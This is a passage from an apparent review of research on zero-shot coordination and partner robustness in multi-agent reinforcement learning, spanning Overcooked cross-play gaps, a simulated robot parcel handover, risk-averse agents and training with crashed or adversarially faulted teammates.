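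An agent can score the same with a stranger as with its training partner and still score low. With ten identical levers, a policy that treats them all alike chooses at random and earns 0.1 with any partner. The paper found that agents could often recover the points they lost to randomness by always taking their most likely action after training. It is unclear how much of the difference in Forced Coordination comes from the entropy coefficient, since the two experiments also differed in other ways. Still, a large cross-play gap may result as much from the training settings as from the task.

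### Unfamiliar situations as a rival explanation

Gessler and colleagues argue that most of the loss in Overcooked comes from poor state coverage rather than incompatible conventions. When they tested the self-play agents from 2019 in Cramped Room with plates left on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although they could still perform every step needed to make soup.

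They use a small game to show that poor coverage alone can make agents fail with strangers. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button is connected to two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights up for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal. The players don't need to agree on a code, because Bob can always tell the animal from whether the bulb's number is odd or even. Yet agents from ten separate self-play runs failed with each other's partners, because each Bob had learned to read only the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices.

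To test the explanation in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues changed the starting situations in training games. They had all ten agents play with one another and saved every tenth situation. Each agent then trained with a copy of itself, as before, but started each game from a randomly chosen saved situation. The researchers repeated this cycle ten times and kept the total amount of training the same. Agents from different runs never trained together, so they could not work out a convention with each other.

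| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Gap before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 255 | 4 | 2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 277 | 276 | 1 | 0 |
| Coordination Ring | 269 | 198 | 71 | 118 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 193 | 8 | 61 |
| Counter Circuit | 184 | 140 | 44 | 104 |

(The gap in Forced Coordination differs from the difference between the scores because of rounding.)

The gap almost disappeared in Forced Coordination, and no pair failed completely in any of the three difficult layouts. In the other two layouts, scores with strangers improved more than the gaps show, because self-play scores rose as well. In Coordination Ring, strangers went from 96 points to 198, close to the 214 that agents had earned with their own partners under ordinary training.

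This is strong evidence that unfamiliar situations cause much of the loss. But the saved situations came from the same ten agents that later served as test partners, so each agent had practised in the situations its future partners would create. A developer who doesn't know the future partners couldn't prepare an agent this way. All ten agents also drew on the same collection of situations, which might have led them to form similar habits even though they never trained together.

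Poor state coverage and dependence on a partner are also harder to separate than the dispute suggests. A cook that has never learned to go back for an abandoned onion has a gap in its state coverage and also lacks a fallback. Starting games with onions already abandoned gives the cook some of the practice it lacks, but its partner is still a copy of itself and may soon collect them. An agent trained this way could learn to recover from an odd situation without learning to cope with a partner that never collects anything.

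In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, mixed pairs still scored about a quarter less than agents in self-play. Coordination Ring allows two equally good directions of travel, so its agents may still follow conflicting conventions. Some of them also discovered a faster routine that earned about 300 points with a copy of themselves, while others stayed near 200. If the faster routine works only when both cooks know it, mixed pairs will score lower even though both agents are competent. Counter Circuit is larger than the other layouts and has more possible situations, so the extra practice may not have covered them all.

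Carroll and colleagues had considered the coverage explanation in 2019 and thought it unlikely, although they accepted that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss. Part of their evidence came from a planner, a program that calculates a nearly optimal joint plan for both cooks, takes the first step, and calculates again based on what its partner did. Unlike a neural network, a planner has no unfamiliar situations. Yet in the two layouts where they could run it, its score fell drastically with the human model. Much of the drop seemed to occur because its plans assumed a partner who moved as efficiently as possible, while people were far slower. Its plans also never involved leaving things on counters, so counter handoffs can't explain its loss. An agent can thus depend heavily on its partner's speed even if no situation is unfamiliar to it.

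### A harder version of Overcooked

Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original Overcooked is a poor test of zero-shot coordination. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, and most layouts have few alternative conventions, so an agent that has seen enough situations needs to infer very little about its partner. They built OvercookedV2 to make coordination matter more. Agents see only nearby squares and start in random positions. Several recipes are possible, and in the new layouts often only one cook can see which one is wanted. A correct dish earns 20 points, and in their experiments a wrong dish lost 20.

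The new layouts differ in how the informed cook can tell its partner the recipe. In one group, it can press a button that shows both cooks the recipe, for a small penalty. In another, there is no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct and can work out a code as they play. In the last group, the informed cook can show the recipe only by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

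Self-play agents invented their own codes, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter, to avoid the point penalty for pressing the button. With strangers, they stood still or kept delivering the wrong dish. In the simpler button layout, they scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with strangers. Starting games from saved situations changed these scores only to 156 and −17. Across the six new layouts, this method closed more than half the gap between the two scores in only one, a demonstration layout where the score with strangers rose from 36 to 112.

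Other-Play, applied here by shuffling the ingredients, usually helped somewhat, but neither it nor training against a pool of partners closed the gap. Gessler and colleagues' results suggest that wider experience can make up for the lack of a shared convention when an agent can see everything it needs, but often cannot when the agent must interpret a message from its partner. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) has since tested AI coding agents on OvercookedV2.

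### Whether the benchmark is at fault

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* that a task for testing cooperation is badly designed if agents can succeed through a fragile convention, and that researchers should fix the task before they blame the learning method.

Their main example is a game in which each of four agents chooses an action and predicts what the other three will choose. Each agent sees the previous actions of its two neighbours, and all four share a reward for correct predictions. Agents trained together fell into fixed patterns of action that were easy to predict, so they could score well without paying close attention to each other, even though the task seems to require it. Agents with memory scored 9.97, close to the best possible, and agents that received no observations still scored about 9.

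Tessera and colleagues then replaced two of the four agents with simple programs that cycle through the actions in order, starting at a random point. The score of the agents with memory fell from 9.97 to 4.80. Agents without observations fell to about the same level, which suggests that the agents with observations had learned to make little use of them. When the researchers trained new agents from scratch with the cycling partners, those with memory learned to identify and predict each partner's cycle. The same kind of network could therefore learn to use observations of its partners when doing so helped.

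This is a good reason not to read high self-play scores as a sign that agents understand one another, but a weaker reason to treat conventions as a flaw in the task. Real tasks often allow conventions, and people rely on them too, as when they all drive on the same side of the road. Wherever the fault lies, a developer whose task permits a shortcut still ends up with an agent that fails when its partner changes.

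Gessler and colleagues also want better tests, but for nearly the opposite reason. They think the original Overcooked game offers too few conventions to test coordination properly, whereas Tessera and colleagues object to games in which following a convention is enough to do well. Both groups would prefer tasks in which an agent has to pay attention to what its partner is doing.

Kang and colleagues used a task in which conventions matter. Four agents start in the middle of a small grid with four goals and earn the most when each stands on a different goal. The 24 ways to assign agents to goals are equally good. Plain self-play agents scored 990 with their own partners and 77 with agents from other training runs. The agents can see the whole grid and have nothing to hand over, so a loss this large can occur without hidden information or a handoff.

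### Whether a second training run counts as a stranger

In most of these experiments, the stranger comes from the same code and settings as the agent it is paired with. Only the random seed differs, the number that determines a training run's random choices. Hu and colleagues describe this kind of pairing, called cross-play, as a "cheap proxy" for tests with less familiar partners. If an agent can't work with other runs of its own training program, it is unlikely to work with anyone else's agent or with a person.

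A good cross-play score is weaker evidence, as the Other-Play study's own test with people shows. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game of Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents trained from other random seeds, but averaged only 9.15 with people. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with people and did better in 15 of 20 comparisons on the same deck, with two ties. These scores include points from games that the team lost by misplaying three cards. The people were not experts, which must account for some of the difference, but agents from other seeds were clearly much easier partners for the self-play agent than people were.

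A stricter test would use agents from different developers. *A New Formalism* argues that developers should agree only on the general idea of a training method and share no seeds, settings or code. In August 2026, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues approximated such a test in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by building 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai. The versions differed in choices that often vary between developers, such as network type, starting weights and learning rate schedule. They trained eight agents with each version and discarded 11 versions whose agents played badly even with their own partners.

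Agents from the remaining versions scored an average of 4.89 with other seeds of the same version and 4.85 with agents from different versions, a difference well within the margin of error. For this method and this game, testing agents with a new seed was a fair substitute for testing them with a new implementation.

The result may not extend to ordinary self-play. Other-Play is designed to prevent arbitrary conventions, so its agents should be less sensitive to such details than most. One research team also created the versions by varying a list of known options, whereas independent developers might interpret the method itself differently. Wolski and colleagues tested only one game and one underlying learning algorithm, and they say the question remains open for other games and algorithms.

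They also point out that the results in many cross-play tables are not independent. Ten agents make 45 pairs, but every agent appears in nine of them. In one version of Other-Play, three of the eight agents were much weaker than the rest and would have lowered the average in most pairings. The Overcooked averages also come from only ten training runs per layout, so a few unusual agents could have changed them considerably.

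### What a partner swap leaves unexplained

A full table of cross-play scores can show whether an agent does badly with everyone or only with certain partners, but not why. If two strangers in Counter Circuit serve almost no soup, several different problems could produce the same low score. The newcomer may never look for onions on the counter, or may collect them too late. It may put its plates where the first cook needs to leave onions, or walk around the ring in the wrong direction. Or the first cook may have stopped working because the newcomer's first unusual move put it in a situation it had never seen.

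The remedies differ, however, because a cook that gives up on onions too soon needs to wait longer, and one that waits forever needs a fallback. Some experimenters therefore keep the familiar partner and change only one thing about it, such as when it reaches for an object in a handover.

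## Experiments that change one property of the partner

A robot receiving a parcel needs a firm grip before the giver lets go. If it reaches too early or too late, it may knock or drop the parcel. In *When Will You Hand It Over?*, Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to receive parcels from a giver that learned alongside it. The robot did badly with unfamiliar givers, so the researchers returned to the familiar giver and changed one of its properties at a time.

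### The parcel handover

The receiver is a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in a physics simulation. It is fixed in place and can move only its waist, one arm and one hand. The giver is a simulated hand holding a half-kilogram parcel. A neural network controls how fast this hand reaches out, makes small corrections to its position and tilt, and signals when to let go. The simulation then releases the parcel only if the robot is touching it, the giver is carrying less than 80 per cent of the weight, and the reach is at least 60 per cent complete. The giver's and receiver's networks both get positions and forces directly, without camera images. The receiver has no access to the giver's commands and has to infer them from the movement of the giver's hand.

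The two networks took turns learning, each for ten rounds while the other stayed fixed. The receiver earned reward for approaching, gripping and holding the parcel, and lost reward for drops, slips and hard contact. The giver had the same reward, minus penalties for carrying the parcel longer, letting go too early or moving unnaturally. Khoshnazar and colleagues ran the training twice, with different random seeds.

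A handover counts as a success only if it is a "supported transfer". After the giver's hand opens, the robot must hold the parcel alone for half a second. Over the whole attempt, the combined support from the two hands may drop below half the parcel's weight for at most a tenth of a second in total. The robot may press on the giver's hand with at most 20 newtons, and the parcel may slip at most 3 centimetres in the robot's grip. A handover in which the parcel falls and is caught therefore counts as a failure.

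Each pairing played through the same 200 scenarios. The receivers from the two training runs succeeded in 95.0 and 89.5 per cent of them with their own givers. The researchers also scripted other givers, which vary in when they start, how fast they reach, how much they hesitate and sway, and when they let go. Both receivers succeeded in only 30.5 per cent of the scenarios with these unfamiliar givers.

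Ordinary cross-play would not have revealed most of this problem. When the researchers swapped givers between the two training runs, the receivers still succeeded in 96.0 and 79.5 per cent of scenarios. Both learned givers had nearly the same timing, usually fully extending the hand between 0.93 and 1.20 seconds after the start.

### Finding out what the receiver relied on

The researchers then tested the receivers with altered givers, without any further training. The table gives the percentage of supported transfers.

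| Giver | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Own giver, unchanged | 95.0 | 87.0 |
| Own giver, no position corrections | 94.0 | 88.5 |
| Own giver, no tilt corrections | 95.0 | 89.0 |
| Own giver, constant reaching speed | 93.5 | 81.5 |
| Own giver, starts one second late | 6.0 | 33.5 |
| Scripted giver, unchanged | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| Scripted giver, earliest start | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| Scripted giver, earliest start, fastest reach, no hesitation or sway | 80.0 | 65.0 |
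| Scripted giver, latest start | 27.0 | 19.5 |

(The second receiver scored 87.0 instead of 89.5 with its own giver because the researchers repeated that test, and repeated tests of the same pair differ by up to 2.5 points.)

The margin of error is up to 7 points, so the giver's fine corrections made no detectable difference. The receivers did almost as well with a giver that reaches at constant speed and can't slow down to wait for the robot. Unlike the Overcooked agents, whose human partners stepped out of the way, the receivers therefore didn't rely on their partner to cover for their mistakes.

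Starting the giver one second late was far more damaging, even though its network, hand and parcel stayed the same. Success fell from 95.0 to 6.0 per cent in one run and from 87.0 to 33.5 per cent in the other. Two runs are too few to tell which drop is more typical.

Making the scripted givers start as early as possible closed about 40 per cent of the gap between strangers and the receiver's own giver. Making them fast and smooth as well closed roughly another 30 per cent, but the researchers changed speed, hesitation and sway at the same time, so it is unclear how much each mattered. Khoshnazar and colleagues call start timing the main cause of the failure, though for strangers it looks more like the largest of several causes.

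Swapping partners alone could not have shown this, because the scripted givers differ from the learned ones in at least five ways, while the delayed giver differs only in timing. The evidence is also stronger because changing the timing in one direction made a working pair fail, and changing it in the other partly fixed a failing one.

An intervention only helps if the experimenter thinks of the right property to test, and a single change can still have several effects. A late giver, for example, also puts the robot in a situation it has never seen, so the delay test can't distinguish dependence from the poor state coverage that Gessler and colleagues blame in Overcooked.

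*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) applies the same approach to agents that are still learning. The experimenters briefly changed one agent's behaviour, then continued training from three identical copies of the run made at that point. In one copy the teammate learned from the disturbance as usual, in another it learned nothing, and in the third it learned but the experimenters then restored its earlier network. The last two gave identical results, so the disturbance could affect the first agent's later learning only through what its teammate had learned and kept. An ordinary graph of training scores would not show this.

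### What goes wrong at the first touch

Khoshnazar and colleagues examined the moment of contact in 100 scenarios with the first receiver. With its own giver, the robot met the parcel about two-thirds of the way through the giver's reach, 9 centimetres from where the reach would end, while the giver's hand was still moving. The robot's hand was open, its thumb pressed on the parcel every time, and it formed a stable grasp in 99 per cent of attempts.

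With the delayed giver, the robot met the parcel 30 centimetres from that point, with its hand already 42 per cent closed. It got its thumb around the parcel in 33 per cent of attempts and formed a stable grasp in 13 per cent. The robot had learned to close its hand at a certain time and place, and did so even when the parcel wasn't there yet.

The shared reward explains why the receiver never had to learn anything else. Any wait delays the reward for both agents, and the giver is also penalized for carrying the parcel longer, so the giver learned to always start at once. The researchers had tried to add variety with a partner pool of up to eight past versions of the giver, adding a new one every 50 rounds of training. But every past version had learned under the same reward and started just as promptly, so the receiver encountered different networks with the same timing.

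### Training with a hidden delay

To repair the receiver, Khoshnazar and colleagues made the giver wait a random time of up to one second before reaching. They raised the maximum gradually and didn't penalise the giver for the wait. The receiver could infer the delay only from the giver's hand. After 300 further updates to each network, the researchers compared this receiver with one that had the same amount of extra training without delays. Each cell below gives the percentages for the first and second training runs.

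| Giver | Before | Extra training only | Hidden delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own giver, no delay | 95.0 / 87.0 | 97.5 / 91.5 | 95.5 / 93.0 |
| Own giver, one second late | 6.0 / 33.5 | 28.0 / 33.5 | 93.5 / 89.0 |
| Scripted giver | 30.5 / 30.5 | 35.0 / 41.0 | 80.5 / 80.0 |
| Scripted giver, latest start | 27.0 / 19.5 | 12.0 / 33.5 | 83.5 / 72.0 |

The receiver did much better with strangers than before and no worse with a prompt partner. The timed fallback in the onion example slightly reduced the payoff when the partner was reliable, but a robot that watches for the giver's hand to move can apparently still take the parcel on time when the giver is prompt.

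The delays in training overlap with the start times of the scripted givers, which makes the test easier. The researchers therefore also tested givers that start later than any delay in training. On a new set of scenarios, success with these givers rose from 23.5 to 77.0 per cent in the first run and from 11.0 to 55.5 per cent in the second. The repair also works in situations the receiver had not practised, though less reliably. It made handovers gentler too. Across eleven kinds of new giver, the share of attempts with contact above 20 newtons fell from 10.7 to 1.9 per cent in the first run and from 7.9 to 2.5 per cent in the second.

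Freezing the giver's network during the extra training gave almost the same results with scripted givers, 79.0 and 80.0 per cent, so the improvement came from the receiver's experience of delays and did not require the giver to learn anything new. Training with hidden delays from the start was less dependable. The receivers succeeded with scripted givers in 49.0 per cent of scenarios in one run and 81.0 per cent in the other.

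### Givers that withdraw the parcel

Every receiver still almost always failed with one kind of giver, which lets go only once the robot is holding still and withdraws for good if the parcel moves more than 3 centimetres before then. The original receivers succeeded with this giver in 4.0 and 3.5 per cent of scenarios, and those trained with hidden delays succeeded in 2.0 and 0.0 per cent.

Khoshnazar and colleagues applied the same remedy to the release by giving the learned giver a hidden condition for letting go in each training episode. In one version, the robot had to carry at least half the weight and keep still for 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. Success with a learned giver that used this condition rose from 24.7 to 79.2 per cent in one run and from 40.3 to 88.3 per cent in the other. With the scripted giver that withdraws, it stayed at 3.5 and 1.5 per cent. The robot had learned to hold still,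 but only after an initial pull, and by then the scripted giver had gone. After training, the robot no longer relied on its partner to let go promptly, but it now relied on its partner to tolerate that pull, as the learned giver did.

No people took part in the study. The researchers designed the scripted givers themselves, and the robot knew the exact position of the parcel, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors. People might hesitate in ways the scripts don't cover, or adjust to a clumsy robot in ways that hide its faults. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, base the delays of simulated training partners on measured human reaction times, but they also haven't yet made their comparison with real people.

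### Changing how fast a cook works

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) varied a partner's speed in Overcooked. The partner could either put ingredients in pots or serve soup, and the researchers set how many steps it had to wait between actions in each job. The agent under test chose the partner's job at every step, so it did best if it noticed which job the partner did faster.

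Agents that had a memory and had trained with partners of many speeds served more soup with new partners than agents that had trained with only one partner. They could also adjust during a game. Halfway through a 600-step test, the researchers swapped a partner that handled ingredients quickly but served slowly for one with the opposite strengths. The agents moved the new partner to the other job, and soup production recovered in all three layouts tested. They had practised for this, since the partner changed in about half of their training games.

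The researchers also trained a simple classifier to read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. It could recover much less from agents that had met the same variety of partners but couldn't choose their partners' jobs. Training with varied partners may therefore help little unless an agent can act on the differences it sees, as the robot in the parcel study could by waiting for a late giver. However, the cooks in this experiment obeyed every instruction immediately, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that must guess whether its partner will pick up an onion.

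### Adding noise to the partner in steps

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, tested partners that are unreliable only some of the time. At each step, the partner performed one fixed action, such as moving in a certain direction, with probability δ, and otherwise followed its trained policy. The researchers measured the share of reward that the agent kept:

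retention = reward at noise level δ ÷ reward with no noise

They expected risk-averse agents to keep more. Such an agent evaluates each action as if an imaginary adversary could make its partner behave worse, but the adversary pays a penalty that grows with the size of the change. With a standard penalty, an action with uncertain reward u has the value:

value = −(1/c) × ln(average of e^(−cu))

Here c sets the degree of caution. A value of c near zero gives the ordinary average, and a very large one gives the worst case. (Gonzales and colleagues call this setting τ. In their formulas a larger τ means more caution, but in their experiments a smaller one does.)

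In the onion example, if the partner takes 90 per cent of passed onions, plain passing and passing with a fallback both average about 11 points. With c = 0.5, the value of plain passing falls to about 6.5 and that of passing with a fallback to about 10.3, while carrying is still worth 8. A cautious cook would therefore strongly prefer the fallback.

The full method estimates the long-term reward for each combination of actions, then finds an equilibrium in which both agents are cautious and slightly random, meaning they choose better actions more often but not always. Gonzales and colleagues compared these agents with slightly random agents that were not cautious and with agents that computed a Nash equilibrium at each step.

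In the Overcooked layout Cramped Room, moderately cautious agents kept 60 to 80 per cent of their reward when 30 per cent of the partner's actions were noise. The two comparison agents and the least cautious agents kept less than 40 per cent. Since randomness alone didn't help, caution is the more likely cause. But the researchers used one random seed, so the 200 test games per noise level can't show whether another training run would produce equally robust agents.

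Some of the loss is unavoidable, because a partner that wastes 30 per cent of its actions does less work. If each cook normally did half the work and nothing else went wrong, the team would keep about 85 per cent of its reward. The real limit is probably lower, since a cook that walks the wrong way has to walk back and may block its partner in such a small kitchen. An agent trained for each noise level would have given a better estimate of what was achievable, as in Carroll and colleagues' experiment with the human models. This noise also makes a partner slower, less predictable and more obstructive at once, so the cause of a failure is harder to identify than with a delayed start.

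The researchers repeated the test in a stag hunt on a small grid. A hare always earns an agent 2 points, while a stag earns it 4 if the other agent brings one too and nothing otherwise. The most cautious agents settled on hares and kept nearly all their reward under noise, while those that had learned to hunt stags lost much of theirs. But without noise the hare teams earned about 20 points per game, compared with about 60 for the most successful stag teams. One of those stag teams could keep 40 per cent of its reward and still have more than a hare team that kept everything, so the share of reward kept under noise is a poor basis for choosing between agents that start from such different scores.

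Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Price of Paranoia* that this kind of caution makes cooperation harder to sustain, because a partner must be more reliable before cooperation seems worthwhile. In the onion example with c = 0.5, the partner must take at least 96 per cent of the onions for plain passing to beat carrying, compared with 60 per cent without caution. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that even agents with no added caution often settled for a safe but inferior outcome in a small grid game, while optimistic agents reached the best one.

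Caution can also encourage cooperation. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, point out that an agent that leaves all the work to its partner has the most to lose if the partner stops, so caution can push it to contribute more. A cautious agent that has learned a fallback can also keep cooperating with a partner that would otherwise be too unreliable. With the same degree of caution, passing with a fallback is better than carrying once the partner takes about 44 per cent of the onions.

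The effect of noise also depends on whose actions it disturbs. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests in games between two teams, in which 10, 20 or 40 per cent of either the opponents' or the teammates' actions were replaced with random ones. When 40 per cent of the opponents' actions were random, both learning methods compared came close to the maximum win rate in familiar settings. When 40 per cent of the teammates' actions were random, performance fell severely, and the method designed to handle variation no longer did significantly better than the standard one. This fits Carroll and colleagues' argument that an opponent's mistakes tend to help an agent while a partner's mistakes hurt it.

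An agent that copes with one kind of noise may still fail with another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a policy could withstand errors in every agent's actions but fail when only one agent received faulty observations.

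## Experiments in which a teammate fails

Experimenters have tested agents with partners that never move, act at random, or act against the team. In a kitchen where cooperation is optional, a partner that stops altogether leaves the other cook to make every soup, while one whose actions are only sometimes random still does some useful work.

### A partner that never moves

Agapiou and colleagues test agents in the Melting Pot version of Counter Circuit with a skilled cook, the same cook half-trained, and a partner that never moves. An agent that relies on handoffs should do well with the skilled cook and very badly with the motionless partner, while an agent with a fallback should still make soup as fast as one cook can alone.

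The published results can't distinguish these two kinds of agent, because the agents never learned to cook. Agapiou and colleagues used three learning methods and trained each agent for a billion steps, but the agents' scores in the kitchens stayed very close to those of an agent acting at random. To treat all their worlds alike, the researchers had left out the small rewards for intermediate steps that Carroll and colleagues used.

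The random agent scored higher than any trained agent when paired with the skilled cook. Both cooks earn the points for every soup, so the random agent benefited from the skilled cook's soups, and it got in the skilled cook's way less than the trained agents did. A high score with a skilled partner can therefore be poor evidence of the tested agent's ability.

The researchers also trained some agents directly with each test partner to estimate the best achievable score. With the motionless partner, these agents did no better than random in Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages or Cramped Room. One cook can make soup in all three kitchens, so the training was at fault. A useful test would probably need the intermediate rewards, which Melting Pot lets researchers switch back on. It would also need the score of a competent cook working alone (zero in Forced Coordination), because an agent whose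 score halves when its partner stops may be doing all that one cook can do.

### Practising with crashed teammates

*Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives a clearer example of learned dependence. Two agents on a 10-by-10 grid have 20 steps to touch two buttons. The team loses 1 point for each step and gains 5 for each button, and the game ends once the agents have touched both. Each agent observes only its own position, so it can't tell whether its partner is working.

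Zhao and colleagues trained one pair with QMIX, a standard method that combines the agents' separate value estimates into one estimate for the team. Each agent learned to take the shortest path to the button near it. When the researchers froze one agent, the other touched its own button and then wandered, which they call "excessive reliance on cooperation". In a second pair, an agent that had practised with crashed partners went on to the second button and finished the task alone. Both pairs completed the game when neither agent was frozen.

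Unlike the timed fallback in the onion example, this one has no downside. A working partner will touch the other button anyway, so what an agent does after touching its own button doesn't affect the score. For the same reason, ordinary training doesn't reward the agent for learning to continue to the other button. The agents and buttons always start in the same places, though, so the agent had to learn only one longer route.

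In the training games with crashes, each agent crashes at the start with probability α and stays crashed until the end. A program called the coach sets α. It can keep α fixed, raise it steadily, or adjust it to the team's results with this rule:

new α = α + ρ × (s − α)

Here s is 1 if the team's performance reaches a chosen threshold and 0 if it does not, and ρ is a small step size. The crash rate rises when the team reaches the threshold and falls when it does not. If the team reaches the threshold a fraction q of the time, the crash rate α changes by ρ × (q − α) on average, so it settles where it equals q. The coach also discards draws in which too many agents crash relative to the current rate, because the team might learn little from such hard games.

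Zhao and colleagues then tested the method in StarCraft, where crashed agents acted at random for the whole battle. The table gives the percentage of battles won when each agent crashed with a probability of 1 or 10 per cent, averaged over five training runs. The agents control the units named first.

| Battle | No crashes in training | Fixed 10% crash rate | Adjusted crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
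| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 67.0 / 56.9 | 86.9 / 74.8 | 88.6 / 79.2 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against the same | 85.3 / 43.6 | 83.6 / 48.1 | 88.0 / 51.7 |
| 8 Marines against 5 Zealots | 94.1 / 71.6 | 90.0 / 78.0 | 94.2 / 81.1 |
| 8 Stalkers against 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 88.6 / 68.6 | 88.9 / 70.0 | 93.9 / 71.3 |

The adjusted crash rate gave the best result in every battle, but much of the improvement has little to do with crashes. When three Stalkers each have a 1 per cent chance of crashing, 97 per cent of battles have no crash. Crash training still raised the win rate at this rate from 67.0 to 88.6 per cent, about as large a gain as at the higher crash rate, so it seems to have made the team better at ordinary battles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents have little incentive to look for better strategies once a simple one wins, and that harder training can push them to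 do so.

The Marines provide better evidence of fault tolerance. At a crash rate of 10 per cent, about 57 per cent of their battles include at least one crashed Marine, compared with 8 per cent at the lower rate. Comparing the win rates at these two crash rates gives a rough estimate of how often each team wins with and without a crash, assuming that several crashes have the same effect as one. By this estimate, the ordinary team won about 98 per cent of battles without a crash and 52 per cent of those with one, while the team that trained with an adjusted crash rate won about 96 and 70 per cent.

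The researchers also looked at how the ordinary team failed, and in one battle a Marine moving at random disrupted a healthy Marine, which then stopped acting sensibly too. The healthy Marine could still move and shoot, so its failure resembles the poor state coverage problem that Gessler and colleagues found in Overcooked.

The adjusted rate needs careful tuning. Zhao and colleagues chose the threshold and step size by trying combinations and keeping the best. In the battle with three Stalkers, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.75 reduced the win rate at 10 per cent crashes from 79.2 to 67.0 per cent, below the 74.8 per cent with a fixed crash rate. A developer who can't tune these settings might do just as well with a fixed rate.

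### Failures partway through a task

A teammate may also fail after the team has started working together. *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three agents that chase a prey and can communicate only over short distances. When the middle agent fails, it can no longer move, sense or communicate. The other two lose a hunter and lose contact with each other, because they relied on the middle agent to connect them.

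Shi and colleagues tell the agents about the failure. Each agent's observation marks every teammate as normal, out of range or failed, and an attention mechanism learns how much weight to give each part of the observation. Games look much alike before a failure but differ widely afterwards, so the training program more often replays the moments that the networks find hardest. The researchers report that the method copes with several types of fault, regardless of which agent fails or when. However, because the agents receive a failure signal, they don't have to work out whether a teammate is slow or broken, which is one of the main difficulties of using a fallback.

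A team has to resume its normal work if a failed teammate recovers, so *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* measures resilience separately from robustness. Robustness is the average reward during a disturbance, and resilience is the average reward after it ends, starting from the situation it left behind. In a kitchen, for example, a robust cook would keep making soup while its partner was frozen, and a resilient cook would return to normal work after the partner recovered, even if leftover onions covered the counter.

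An agent can be robust without being resilient, and vice versa. The study describes policies that performed reliably under constant disturbance but failed when they started from unusual situations, often because they had seen few of them in training. Other policies recovered well but could not act precisely while the disturbance continued. The saved starting situations that Gessler and colleagues used in Overcooked give agents practice in resilience but not in robustness.

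### Choosing the worst moment for a fault

Many random faults do little harm because they happen when the team doesn't need the faulty agent. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, therefore train a program to find the moments when a fault does the most damage. Their method, MARTA, adds two learners to the team during training. One, the Switcher, decides at each step whether an agent should malfunction and which one. The other, the Adversary, then chooses that agent's actions, either at random or to reduce the team's reward as much as possible. The other agents continue with their own policies and learn to cope. The team needs neither extra learner after training.

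The Switcher's reward is the negative of the team's reward, minus a penalty c for each malfunction. It therefore gains from a malfunction only if the expected harm to the team is greater than c. In Traffic Junction, a game in which agents must drive through intersections without colliding, the Switcher concentrated malfunctions at the intersections and at the entrances and exits. The locations it chooses are useful for identifying where a team depends most on each member.

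The team tries to reach the minimax value of this game. For a starting situation s, team policy π and Switcher policy g, this is:

v*(s) = max over π of [ min over g of v(s | π, g) ]

Here v is the team's expected total reward, with later rewards counting less. The inner minimum finds the faults that hurt a given team policy most, and the outer maximum finds the policy that does best under those faults. The minimax value is thus the expected total reward that the team can guarantee. Mguni and colleagues prove that this value exists, is unique, and stays the same if the minimum and maximum are swapped. They also prove that their learning rule converges to it when values are stored in a table, and that a version using weighted sums of fixed features converges to an approximation. The proofs don't extend to the deep neural networks used in the experiments.

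The onion example from the theory section shows why the cost of a malfunction matters. Suppose that the cook settles on one option and the Switcher then decides whether to stop the partner from taking the onion. As before, the loss is 10 points for plain passing, 4.5 for passing with the fallback and 0 for carrying. The cook would then earn the following:

| Cost of a malfunction to the Switcher | Pass | Pass with fallback | Carry |
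|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 | 11.5 | 8 |
| 12 | 12 | 11.5 | 8 |

When the Switcher's penalty for using a malfunction is low, the cook does best by refusing to cooperate. When the penalty is very high, the Switcher never uses malfunctions, and the cook learns plain passing, as it would in self-play. The fallback is the best option only if the penalty is between 4.5 and 10. Mguni and colleagues warn more generally that a penalty near zero makes teams overly cautious. Since the right penalty is often hard to choose, they also propose a version with a fixed limit on the number of malfunctions.

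### How much MARTA improves a team

Mguni and colleagues added MARTA to QMIX and to VDN, an older method that adds up the agents' value estimates. The table gives the average final score in games with faults, over three training runs.

| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | VDN | VDN with MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3 agents | 1.14 | 2.45 | 2.57 | 5.57 |
| StarCraft, 5 agents | 4.87 | 6.08 | 6.05 | 7.31 |
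| StarCraft, 8 agents | 4.18 | 4.57 | 5.08 | 5.58 |
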